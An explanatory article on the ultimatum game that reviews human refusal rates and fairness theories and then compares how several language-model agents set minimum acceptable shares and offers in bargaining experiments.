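# How AI negotiating agents respond to unequal offers

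## What is the ultimatum game, and how often do people refuse low offers?

An AI negotiating agent is a computer program that makes and answers offers for a person or firm, called its principal. Two agents can bargain without human involvement. Suppose one is buying a used delivery van and the other is selling it. The van is worth $10,000 to the buyer. The seller's reservation price, the worst price they would accept, is $9,000. A sale creates a total gain, or surplus, of $1,000, and the price determines how much each side gets. At $9,500, each side gains $500. Now suppose the selling agent asks for $9,900 and says the price is final. The buying agent can accept and gain $100 for its principal, or refuse and leave both sides with no gain.

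For more than forty years, economists have studied how people respond to unequal offers, mostly with a simple game called the ultimatum game. Researchers who test AI agents use the same game and compare the agents' results with those from people.

### The rules, and what theory predicts

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10. The other player, the responder, accepts or refuses the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder cannot make a counter-offer, and in the standard version neither player knows who the other is. An offer of $2 is unequal because it gives the responder clearly less than half.

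In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) write the sum as *p*, the proposer's share as *x* and the responder's as *y*, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder's answer δ is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", so the proposer earns δ*x* and the responder earns δ*y*.

The standard prediction comes from backward induction, which means starting at the last decision and working back. Take a responder who cares only about money. Facing $2, this player chooses between $2 and nothing, and takes the $2. The same goes for one cent. Only an offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent. Now step back to the proposer, who also cares only about money and knows that the responder does too. Every cent beyond the first is a cent given away, so the proposer offers one cent and keeps $9.99. (A proposer who expects an indifferent responder to say yes can offer zero.)

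A responder might try to get more by vowing to refuse anything under $5. If the proposer believed the vow, offering $5 would be the best reply. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing plans alone, and a similar threat can support any other split of the $10. But once the proposer has offered $1, carrying out the threat would cost the responder a dollar and gain nothing, because the game ends there. A stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring each player's choice to be best for that player at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Under this standard, the proposer offers one cent or nothing.

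All of this assumes that players care only about their own money. Refusing a positive offer contradicts that assumption, but as Güth and Kocher point out, it does not show that the responder is irrational in a broader sense. Refusing can be consistent with the preferences of someone who minds getting much less than the other player.

### Two kinds of AI player

Most of the AI agents in these experiments are built on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and have usually been trained further to follow instructions. To make one play, a researcher writes out the rules as text and reads the model's move from its reply. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, for example, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) cast ten models as proposers. They used the written instructions from an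 experiment with human players, stated a hypothetical sum at stake and asked for only a number. They put each version of the question to each model 150 times. Repetition is useful because a model picks each piece of its reply partly at random, so the same text can produce different offers.

The other kind of agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it comes to repeat the actions that have earned it more reward. A simple agent of this kind gets no instructions in words and needs no notion of fairness to learn. It tries the actions available to it (for a responder, accepting or refusing each size of offer), receives a number after each try, and shifts towards whatever has scored well. If the number is the money won, accepting $1 scores 1 and refusing it scores 0, so enough practice should in principle push the agent towards accepting.

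The two kinds overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. But their starting points differ a lot, because a language model has already learned patterns of behavior from human writing, quite possibly including writing about the ultimatum game.

### What people do

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. Their 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 percent, and seven of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. Two responders refused, one of them turning down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered an equal split. Responders refused five of the 21 offers.

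Many more experiments followed. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the sum and responders refused 16 percent of the offers. The refusal rate covers all offers, most of which were not very low, so it understates how often people refuse low ones.

Refusals rise sharply as offers shrink. In Güth and Kocher's survey, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. They refuse offers below a third often enough to make them a poor choice for the proposer, and below 20 percent the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero. Polachek and colleagues summarize the literature more cautiously, writing that responders "often" refuse offers below 20 percent. Their wording is probably safer, because the rate varies with the place, the stakes and how the experimenter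 asks.

These refusals change what a selfish proposer should do. Someone who offers $2 out of $10 keeps $8 if the responder agrees. On average, that beats a sure $5 from an equal split only if more than five responders in eight accept. Güth and Kocher report that, given actual refusal rates, proposers earn the most by offering around 40 percent or an equal split. A large offer can therefore come from self-interest rather than generosity. Researchers separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the second player can't refuse. Proposers typically give less there, on average a little over a quarter of the money.

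Practice does not lead people to play as theory predicts. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that experienced proposers offer about 3 percentage points less than beginners, but that experience has no clear effect on refusals. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which people played 100 rounds with changing partners. Proposers quickly settled on offering an equal share, and responders on demanding one.

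### A live offer or a stated threshold

Experimenters can show responders an actual offer and ask whether they accept it. Or, before responders see any offer, experimenters can ask for the smallest share they would take, called the minimum acceptable share. A responder who names 30 percent accepts an offer of 35 percent and refuses one of 25 percent.

Asking people for a threshold, the lowest offer they would accept, is efficient because one answer covers every possible offer, including low ones that few proposers make. It assumes that a person who would accept 30 percent would also accept 60. That holds for most people, but Güth and Kocher note that a few refuse offers of more than half.

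Comparing studies with similar offers and stakes, Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher when responders stated a threshold than when they answered a live offer. That is a large difference, given an overall average of 16 percent. They take it as support for an older suggestion that stating a threshold makes people think harder about fairness. Whatever the reason, comparing an AI agent that answers live offers with people who stated thresholds would make the agent look more accommodating than it is.

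The comparison with language models is also imperfect because Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments with hypothetical money. Their averages describe people who stood to lose real cash, while a language model gives up only a figure in its instructions.

### Differences between societies

The averages also hide large differences between places. The table shows some of the figures that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected.

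| Place | Number of results | Average offer (% of the sum) | Offers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1 | 26.0 | 4.8 |
| Spain | 1 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Mongolia | 2 | 35.5 | 5.0 |
| Germany | 1 | 36.7 | 9.5 |
| Papua New Guinea | 2 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Eastern United States | 22 | 40.5 | 17.2 |
| Western United States | 6 | 42.6 | 9.4 |
| Japan | 3 | 44.7 | 19.3 |
| Paraguay | 1 | 51.0 | 0.0 |

The Peruvian figures come from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who ran the game with 21 participants among the Machiguenga of the Amazon. Their offers were the lowest in the collection, yet only one was refused. Proposers in the one Spanish study offered nearly the same share on average, but responders refused about six times as often. Henrich and colleagues later ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and again found wide variation. In some societies with strong traditions of gift-giving, proposers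 made high offers and responders were more likely to refuse them. Elsewhere, people expected low offers and accepted them.

It is hard to say how much of this is cultural. Most rows in the table rest on one or two studies, usually from a single city per country. Two teams that compared Japan with the United States reached opposite conclusions about which country's proposers offer more. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the results by region, they found no significant differences in offers, but they did find differences in refusals. Responders in Asia refused about 13 percentage points more often than those in the eastern United States (a result that only just passes a lenient statistical test), and responders in the western United States refused about 7 points less often than those in the east. None of the national measures they tested (individualism, trust, respect for authority, income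 and inequality) explained refusals.

The human refusal rate depends on which people are studied, and the available data are weighted towards students in rich countries. Of the 75 results, 28 came from the United States, and in nearly two-thirds most of the players were economics or business students.

### Larger sums

The typical sum in these experiments was about $10, so refusing a $1 offer to make a point cost people little. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, observe that many people might refuse 1 percent of $10 but far fewer would refuse 1 percent of $10 million.

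Earlier tests of this had mixed results. Andersen and colleagues cite three of them as evidence that responders hardly change their behavior as the sum grows. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite the same research teams as finding that larger sums don't change offers but make refusals rarer. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' own pooled data, raising the sum by 1 percent of a country's annual income per head is associated with a refusal rate about 1 percentage point lower, which is a weak effect at ordinary laboratory stakes. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) reviewed this literature in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* and found no clear common result. This is partly because proposers seldom make very low offers, so there are few chances to see how responders react to them when a lot of money is at stake.

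Andersen and colleagues designed their experiment around that problem. They ran it in villages in Northeast India, where wages were low enough for a research budget to cover very large stakes. According to Polachek and colleagues, 916 people took part, and the sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. To encourage low offers, Andersen's team reminded proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount.

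As the sum rose, proposers offered a smaller share of it, though more rupees. Andersen and colleagues report that responders also became less likely to refuse the same percentage offer. A blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), gives refusal rates for the two highest stakes. Responders refused one offer in 24 when the sum was worth about a year's income, and more than a quarter of offers when it was worth about a month's income.

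Only the first of those counts fits the theory, and its sample is small. One refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent. The figure for a month's income is in some ways more surprising, because a responder who turned down a fifth of that sum gave up most of a week's pay to leave a stranger with nothing. Very large stakes seem to make people more willing to accept a bad split, but refusals may become rare only when the stakes are far larger than in almost any other experiment.

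## Why do people refuse unequal offers?

A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Researchers have suggested four main explanations. People may dislike ending up with less than someone else. They may want to punish a proposer who chose to treat them badly, which is part of what economists call reciprocity, along with rewarding kindness. They may refuse before their anger has cooled. Or they may be acting on a habit from everyday life, where someone who accepts a bad deal can expect more of them.

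All four explanations predict that people refuse low offers, so experimenters can't use refusal rates in the ordinary ultimatum game to distinguish between them. They therefore change the game, for example by having a computer make the offer or by letting the proposer keep their share even if the offer is refused.

### Dislike of unequal results

Some early evidence came from longer games, in which a responder who refuses can make a counter-offer. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, Ochs and Roth (1989) studied players who took turns making offers while delay reduced the value of the money. A player might, for example, refuse $3 out of $10 and then, after the sum shrinks to $5, propose an equal split that gives them only $2.50. In their survey *Other-Regarding Preferences*, Cooper and Kagel (2013) report that in 81 percent of the counter-offers, players proposed less money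 for themselves than they had just refused. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from earlier experiments.

These players asked for less money than they had been offered, so they probably weren't holding out for more. They seem to have given up money for a more equal split. But their counter-offers also took money from the person who had made the low offer, so a wish to punish would explain them too.

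The best-known model of the first motive is inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to avoid an unequal result. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people care only about their own money, while others also mind having less or more than the other player. For two players, they write a player's satisfaction, or utility, as

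*U* = *m* − α × max(*t* − *m*, 0) − β × max(*m* − *t*, 0)

Here *m* is the player's own money and *t* is the other player's. The term max(*t* − *m*, 0) is how far the other player is ahead, or zero if they are not. The envy parameter, α, sets how much the player minds being behind, and β sets how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1.

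An offer of $2 out of $10 leaves the responder $6 behind. If α is 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4. Refusing is worth 0, because both players get nothing and neither is ahead, so the responder refuses. If α is 0.25, accepting is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the responder accepts.

The same comparison gives a general threshold. Set the total at 1 and let *s* be the share on offer, where *s* is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). The responder accepts if this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in *s* gives *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so the minimum acceptable share is

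*s* = α / (1 + 2α)

This share is always below half, because half of the denominator is α + 0.5, which is larger than the numerator, α. An equal split has no inequality, so even a very envious responder gains by accepting it. The responder also gains from any offer above half, because β is less than 1. The model therefore doesn't account for the few people who refuse more than half of the money.

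The table gives the threshold for several values of α. The last column shows the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, which they chose to match earlier ultimatum game results.

| Envy parameter (α) | Minimum acceptable share | Lowest acceptable offer out of $10 | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Any positive amount | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | $2.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | $3.33 | 30% |
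| 2 | 40% | $4.00 | none |
| 4 | 44% | $4.44 | 10% |

With this mix, 70 percent of responders would refuse a 20 percent offer, 40 percent would refuse a 30 percent offer and 10 percent would refuse a 40 percent offer. A proposer who cares only about money would do best by offering a third. Nine in ten responders would accept, so the proposer would keep 60 percent of the total on average. Everyone would accept 44 percent, but the proposer would then keep only 56 percent.

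The threshold also applies to the van sale, where the final price gave the buyer 10 percent of the surplus. That share is the threshold for an α of 0.125, so a buyer who minded being behind any more than that would refuse the deal, provided they knew how much the seller stood to gain.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000, in which people compare their own share with an equal share of the total rather than with each other player's share. Cooper and Kagel note that the two models make similar predictions in most games and differ mainly when there are more than two players.

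Both models must also explain why people sometimes accept almost nothing. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced several responders at once. If any accepted, the deal went ahead with one of them, picked at random. By the fifth and last round, the average minimum acceptable share was below 5 percent, and 71 percent of responders set theirs at zero. Inequity aversion can account for this. When somebody else is likely to accept, refusing doesn't prevent the unequal result and only leaves the refuser with nothing. With five responders and the mix of people in the table, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one cares only about money. But a wish to punish would lead to the same behavior, since a refusal can't hurt a proposer who has another taker.

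According to Cooper and Kagel, Avner Shaked objected that the model can produce almost any outcome, from fierce competition to full cooperation, depending on the parameter values a researcher picks. Cooper and Kagel think it is too strict to hold the model to exact predictions. Still, an α estimated from someone's refusals only summarizes those refusals unless it also predicts what that person does in a different game.

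### Punishment of unkind choices

In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. Whether an action is kind depends on what else the player could have done. Roughly, Rabin treats an action as unkind if it gives the other player less than the midpoint between the most and the least the first player could have given without wasting money.

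On this measure, whether an offer of $2 is kind depends on what else the proposer could have offered. If the proposer could have offered $5 instead, the midpoint is $3.50 and $2 is unkind. If the only alternative was to offer nothing, the midpoint is $1 and $2 is kind. The alternatives make no difference to a responder who cares only about results, because accepting gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2 either way.

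Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested exactly this difference. Their proposers had 10 units to divide and chose between two splits. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other changed from game to game:

- 5 for each player
- 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder
- 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder
- 8 and 2 again, so that the proposer had no real choice

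Responders said in advance whether they would accept each possible split. They refused the 8–2 split most often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and least often when the alternative was 10–0, which would have given them nothing. Cooper and Kagel report that 18 percent refused it when the proposer had no choice. Proposers seem to have expected this. Only 31 percent chose 8–2 over 5–5, while 73 percent chose it over 2–8 and all of them chose it over 10–0.

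These results are a problem for a model based only on the final split. Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder whose α is above one-third should refuse 2 out of 10 in all four games. Fehr and Schmidt had partly allowed for this by saying that α might reflect a reaction to bad intentions as well as a dislike of inequality, and could be lower when chance sets the offer. But they expected α to stay the same across games in which a person deliberately makes the offer, and refusal rates differed even among the three games where a person did.

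The 18 percent is also well below the 70 percent that the mix of people in the table would imply for a 20 percent offer. The comparison is rough because Fehr and Schmidt based their mix on different experiments, but it suggests that dislike of inequality alone explains a minority of refusals.

Rabin's measure doesn't fit the results perfectly either. When the alternative is 2–8, the midpoint for the responder is 5, so an offer of 2 should seem even less kind than when the alternative is an equal split. Yet responders refused it less often. They apparently didn't blame proposers for declining to give away most of the money. Responders seem to care whether the proposer passed over a split they could reasonably expect the proposer to choose.

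Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, varied who made the offer. Participants stated the lowest amount they would accept from a proposer who would keep the rest, from a third person with nothing at stake, or from a computer that picked the split at random. They demanded significantly less from the computer than from either human, and their demands of the two humans did not differ significantly. A person's choice of an unequal split was therefore enough to provoke refusals, even when that person had nothing to gain. Some participants also refused unequal splits that the computer had picked at random, which fits a dislike of inequality.

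Alan Sanfey and colleagues later found the same general pattern in a brain-scanning experiment published in 2003. Their responders refused low offers more often when they believed a person had made them than when the offers came from a computer.

Blount's experiment also shows how much the procedure can matter. In the version described above, participants named their minimum before they knew whether they would be proposers or responders. In another version, with the same money at stake, they knew they would be responders and saw the range of offers they might receive. Cooper and Kagel, reading from Blount's graphs, estimate that the share of people willing to take $1 or less from a self-interested proposer rose from under 35 percent to over 60 percent. People were still more willing to accept low offers from the computer.

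Reducing inequality may not be a strong motive. Charness and Rabin found that people cared more about increasing everyone's payoffs, especially those of the people with least, than about making payoffs more equal. A responder with those priorities has little reason to refuse, since refusing leaves both sides with nothing. But Charness and Rabin also found that people sometimes punish unfair behavior, and that they become less willing to make sacrifices for others who won't make any themselves.

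### When refusing does not hurt the proposer

In a two-player ultimatum game, refusing an unequal offer both makes the result equal and punishes the proposer. Adding a third person separates the two effects. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment in which Kagel and Wolfe had one player propose how to divide $15 among three people. The responder was then chosen at random from the other two. If the responder refused, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third person received a fixed prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12.

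Responders refused 20 percent of offers when the prize was $12 and 21 percent when it was zero. With a $12 prize, refusing a low offer can leave the responder further behind than accepting it, so someone who only wants to reduce inequality should almost always accept. The responders were willing to punish the proposer even if that made another person much richer than they were.

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle came closer to isolating punishment by changing who would benefit from the offer. In some of their games, the proposer divided $10 with the responder. If the responder refused, both got nothing and a third person got $0, $5 or $10. In other games, the proposer divided the $10 between the responder and the third person and kept none of it. If the responder refused, those two got nothing and the proposer got $0, $5 or $10.

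The responder's possible payoffs are the same in both kinds of game. Accepting a $2 offer, for example, always gives the responder $2, one of the other players $8 and the third nothing. But responders refused significantly more often when the $8 would have gone to the proposer, which a dislike of inequality can't explain. A wish to punish the proposer can't explain every refusal either, because some responders refused low offers when the proposer would get nothing either way. Cooper and Kagel conclude that intentions seem to matter more than the distribution of money, but that the distribution clearly matters too.

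The impunity game removes both motives for refusing. The proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, so refusing doesn't punish them. If the responder refuses $2 out of $10, the proposer still gets $8 and the responder gets nothing. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and refusing is worth −8α. Accepting is better for every value of α, because refusing costs the responder $2 and widens the gap from $6 to $8.

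Even so, some people refuse unfair offers in this game. They may be too angry or too proud to take part in a deal they find insulting. Refusing here does not make the result fairer, so people who refuse in the ordinary game may not always be trying to make it fairer either.

### Anger and habit

In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg (2006) builds a model around anger. He assumes that responders require proposers to have some minimum concern for others, and that a low offer makes responders angry mainly because it shows that the proposer falls short.

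Two experiments in Cooper and Kagel's survey suggest that anger is an important reason for refusals. Xiao and Houser let some responders send the proposer a written message along with their decision. For offers of 20 percent or less, the refusal rate fell from 60 percent without messages to 32 percent with them. Responders answered about 80 percent of these low offers with a message expressing negative emotions. Many people apparently wanted to express their anger to the proposer, and refused the money mainly when they couldn't do so in a message.

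Grimm and Mengel had responders spend about ten minutes on an unrelated questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding. With this delay, the refusal rate for low offers (20 to 30 percent of the total) fell from between 60 and 80 percent to 20 percent. The delay changed neither the split nor the proposer's choice, so we would not expect such a large fall if responders refused out of a stable dislike of inequality or a settled wish to punish.

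Anger, however, is compatible with the other explanations. Blount's and Falk's results suggest that people often get angry because another person chose to treat them worse than necessary. Anger may be how people experience a wish to punish, and the effect of the delay suggests that much of this wish fades quickly.

The habit explanation concerns where these reactions come from. Outside the laboratory, people often bargain with the same partners again, and others may hear how they behaved. Someone who is known to accept 10 percent will probably keep getting offers of 10 percent, so refusing can pay in the long run. People may then react in the same way in an anonymous, one-off game, where it can't help them. (If they really will meet the proposer again, refusing may simply be an investment in better offers.)

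This explanation is hard to test because it is compatible with most of the others. Anger at low offers could be the habit. Habit could also explain why people accept more offers from a computer that picks numbers at random, since such a computer won't learn from their refusal. Oosterbeek and colleagues did not find that people accept more offers with practice, which counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which people refuse only because they haven't yet adjusted to an unfamiliar game.

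### When responders do not know the total

A responder who doesn't know the total can't tell whether an offer is unequal. An offer of $5 is half of $10 but a quarter of $20, so a proposer dividing $20 can falsely present it as an equal split. Responders who care about their share should therefore refuse more often when they know the total, while those who care only about how much money they get should accept in either case.

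Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that responders refused more often when they knew the total, and that proposers offered more when responders had this information. Telling responders the average offer others had received had effects of a similar size. Dislike of a gap in income doesn't easily explain why knowing the average matters, because a responder who minds earning less than other responders would fall further behind them by refusing. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that people instead compare an offer with a norm of what is fair, and that the average offer helps them work out what the norm is.

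### What would show that an agent refuses for fairness?

Refusals in a single game are weak evidence of any motive. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a guide for teachers, recommends adding dictator games as controls to tell reciprocity from dislike of inequality. In these games, a player chooses between the same sets of payoffs without having received an offer, so there is nobody to punish. Fehr and Schmidt suggest estimating a person's parameters in one game and checking whether they predict that person's behavior in other games.

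The same approach works for any agent, human or artificial. To say that an agent refuses for reasons of fairness, one would have to observe the following:

- The agent refuses even in a single game with a partner it will not meet again, and it understands that it will get nothing.
- Its refusals depend on its share and not just on the amount. For example, it refuses $2 out of $10 but accepts $2 out of $4.
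- It accepts when refusing would neither make the result more equal nor punish the proposer, as in the impunity game.
- Its refusals respond to how the offer came about, or persist regardless, in a way that identifies the motive. An agent that refuses unequal splits even when chance sets them dislikes inequality. An agent that refuses mainly when the proposer passed over a fairer split is showing reciprocity.
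- Its minimum acceptable share stays roughly the same when the experimenter rewords the question, and it helps predict what the agent does in other games.

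## How often do language models refuse low offers?

Language models differ so widely in which offers they refuse that no single refusal rate describes them. In an experiment with six models, one accepted almost any positive amount, while another accepted only offers of nearly half or more. The same model's answers can also vary widely with the size of the sum and with whether the prompt describes the other player as a person or an AI.

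Early studies, such as those by Fulin Guo (2023) and Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024), tested whether chatbots behave like people in economic games. Guo argued that ChatGPT largely did, including in the ultimatum game. The models in those studies are now long out of date, and later experiments have compared more models.

### The lowest share that six models would take

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, two Llama models from Meta and Mistral 7B. (27B means 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models are usually more capable.)

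Araujo and Uhlig described the rules to each model and asked for its minimum acceptable share, rather than having it play a live game. In some prompts the model was the responder itself, and in others it advised a human responder. The proposer was either a person or another AI. They tested all four combinations with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They put each version to each model 50 times (100 times in early runs), starting afresh each time, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. The model had to write its reasons first and then a number between 0 and 1.

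The first column of figures in the table averages over all the sums and pairings. The other two columns give estimates for two AIs dividing $10. These come from Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, which fit a straight line to how the answers change with the sum.

| Model | Minimum share, all cases (%) | Minimum share, AI against AI, $10 (%) | Offer, AI against AI, $10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
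| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 19.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.5 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | 22.9 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7 | 45.7 | 57.0 |

GPT-5 mini comes very close to the standard prediction for a responder who cares only about money. At the other extreme, Mistral usually requires an equal split, though its answers vary a lot. Based on the overall averages, four of the six models would accept a 30 percent offer, while Mistral and the small Llama would refuse it. Only GPT-5 mini would clearly accept 5 percent.

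The way Araujo and Uhlig asked probably doesn't explain why these thresholds are low. People refuse more offers when they state a threshold than when they respond to an actual offer. If models do the same, they would accept even lower offers in a real game. But models may not share this pattern, and a model's stated threshold may not match what it does in a game.

A refusal rate also means something different for a model than for a group of people. When 40 percent of human responders refuse an offer, the figure describes a mix of people, some of whom would accept almost anything. But Araujo and Uhlig found that most models answered the same prompt in much the same way each time. A model with a steady threshold of 16 percent would nearly always refuse a 10 percent offer and accept a 20 percent offer. How often AI agents refuse therefore depends heavily on which model a firm chooses and how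 the firm words the task.

### How the sum and the players change the answer

Three of the six models settled for a smaller share as the sum grew, as people do when the stakes are very large. The fitted estimate of the share they would settle for falls from a little over 20 percent at $10 to 3 or 4 percent at $10,000 for DeepSeek and Gemma, and from 43 to 29 percent for the small Llama. The sum made no significant difference to Mistral or to GPT-5 mini, which already settled for almost nothing.

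The minimum share Llama 3.3 70B would accept instead rose with the sum, almost entirely because of the case where it faced another AI on its own behalf. In that case, the minimum rose by about 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum, from 2 percent at $10 to about 36 percent at $1,000. In the other three pairings, it started at about 7 percent and fell slightly. No obvious motive explains this pattern. A responder who dislikes inequality might demand the same share whatever the sum, and one who weighs the cost of refusing should demand a smaller share as that cost rises.

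The small Llama's responses to low offers depended heavily on how the players were described, even though the payoffs were the same. When it advised a human responder, it recommended refusing anything below half, at every sum and against either kind of proposer. When it played for itself against another AI, its threshold for accepting fell from 23 percent at $10 to about 4 percent at $1,000.

The six models did not all respond in the same direction. Averaged over the other conditions, the small Llama demanded 30 points more for a human than for itself, while DeepSeek demanded 11 points less and the large Llama 10 points less. Facing a human proposer rather than an AI raised the small Llama's threshold by 13 points and lowered the large Llama's by 15. The two Llama models come from the same developer but responded in opposite ways to both changes, so a firm can't infer how its agent will behave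 from tests of a related model.

### Generous offers leave little to refuse

Whether two agents reach a deal depends on the offer as well as the threshold. Araujo and Uhlig tested the same six models as proposers, and their average offers across all cases ranged from 7.5 percent of the sum (GPT-5 mini) to 68 percent (the small Llama). Mistral averaged 62 percent, and people seldom offer so much. Llama 3.3 70B offered almost everything when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 percent when it advised a human.

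If each model played against a copy of itself for $10, most games should end in a deal, because every model's average offer is well above its minimum share (the table's last two columns). Refusals become likely when different models play each other. GPT-5 mini's average offer of 8.8 percent meets the minimum share of another GPT-5 mini or the large Llama, but it is below the minimum of the other four models.

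A model can also misjudge what offers another copy of itself would accept. DeepSeek advised human proposers to offer an AI about 10 percent, whatever the sum. As an AI responder facing a human, its minimum was about 27 percent of $10 and somewhat less of larger sums, but still more than 10 percent. A DeepSeek responder would therefore have refused every offer that followed this advice, and Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the person making the offers would lose all the money they could have earned.

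The same estimate for the other cases uses each model's own average threshold for an AI responder and an assumed threshold of 25 percent for a human one. All six models earned less than they could have, some because they offered too little and others because they offered far more than necessary. The exact losses depend on the assumed thresholds, since a slightly different threshold can turn a refused offer into an accepted one.

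Araujo and Uhlig also read the reasons that the models gave. They sorted them into three broad groups:

- Some reasoned backward from the responder's choice. GPT-5 mini, for example, argued that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer should offer 1 percent.
- Others appealed to equality. In one answer, DeepSeek recommended an equal split of $10 so that both players would have a reason to accept.
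- A third group recommended giving the responder most of the money to make sure of a deal. Mistral suggested that a human proposer keep $1 and give an AI $9.

Concern about refusal appears in all three groups. The models' output often mentioned fairness, but mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the very generous offers to the risk of refusal rather than to altruism.

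The written reasons are weak evidence, as Araujo and Uhlig warn, because they may not describe how the model arrived at its number. Some are also wrong about the game. A few models called it "zero-sum", although a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and others recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Their explanation is plausible for models trained to be helpful and polite, but they did not compare the same model before and after this training.

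Taking away the responder's power to refuse is a more direct test of whether proposers make generous offers to avoid refusal. Polachek and colleagues had their ten models play the ultimatum game and the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse. They used Andersen and colleagues' instructions, which encourage low offers, and told the models to respond as if they were human. A proposer who gives money away only to avoid refusal should give less in the dictator game.

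| Model | Average offer in the ultimatum game (%) | Gives less when the other player can't refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No |

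Human proposers who read the same instructions offered 19 percent on average. Five of the models behaved as expected if they feared refusal. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing in the dictator game and, in the ultimatum game, reasoned about how little it could offer without being refused. The other five gave more when the responder had no power, which is hard to explain by a fear of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig tested different models with different prompts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the reason a model gives for its generosity may not be the real one.

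The size of the sum affected the offers, but rarely in a simple way. Polachek and colleagues used sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. DeepSeek-R1's share was roughly flat above 20 rupees, and the other eight models' shares went up and down. Most models also offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, which had made no significant difference to people. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, four of the six models offered a smaller share of larger sums, Gemma offered a larger share, and GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed.

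If two copies of GPT-5.1 played live, the responder would rarely receive an offer of 10 percent, so a low refusal rate would be weak evidence of how it would respond to one. One solution is to set the offers in advance.

### Live offers and repeated games

Several experiments present a model with fixed offers. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the prompt states how many of the proposer's 100 tokens are on offer, and the responder accepts or rejects. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sums from 2 to 10 and repeats each setting 100 times. It defines the model's threshold as the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time. Fixed offers measure how a model responds to a specific offer, and they can expose inconsistencies such as accepting 30 percent but refusing 40. Other researchers ask for the threshold directly.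 In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model names the smallest amount it would accept out of $100. Results from the two methods aren't interchangeable unless someone has checked that they agree for the model in question.

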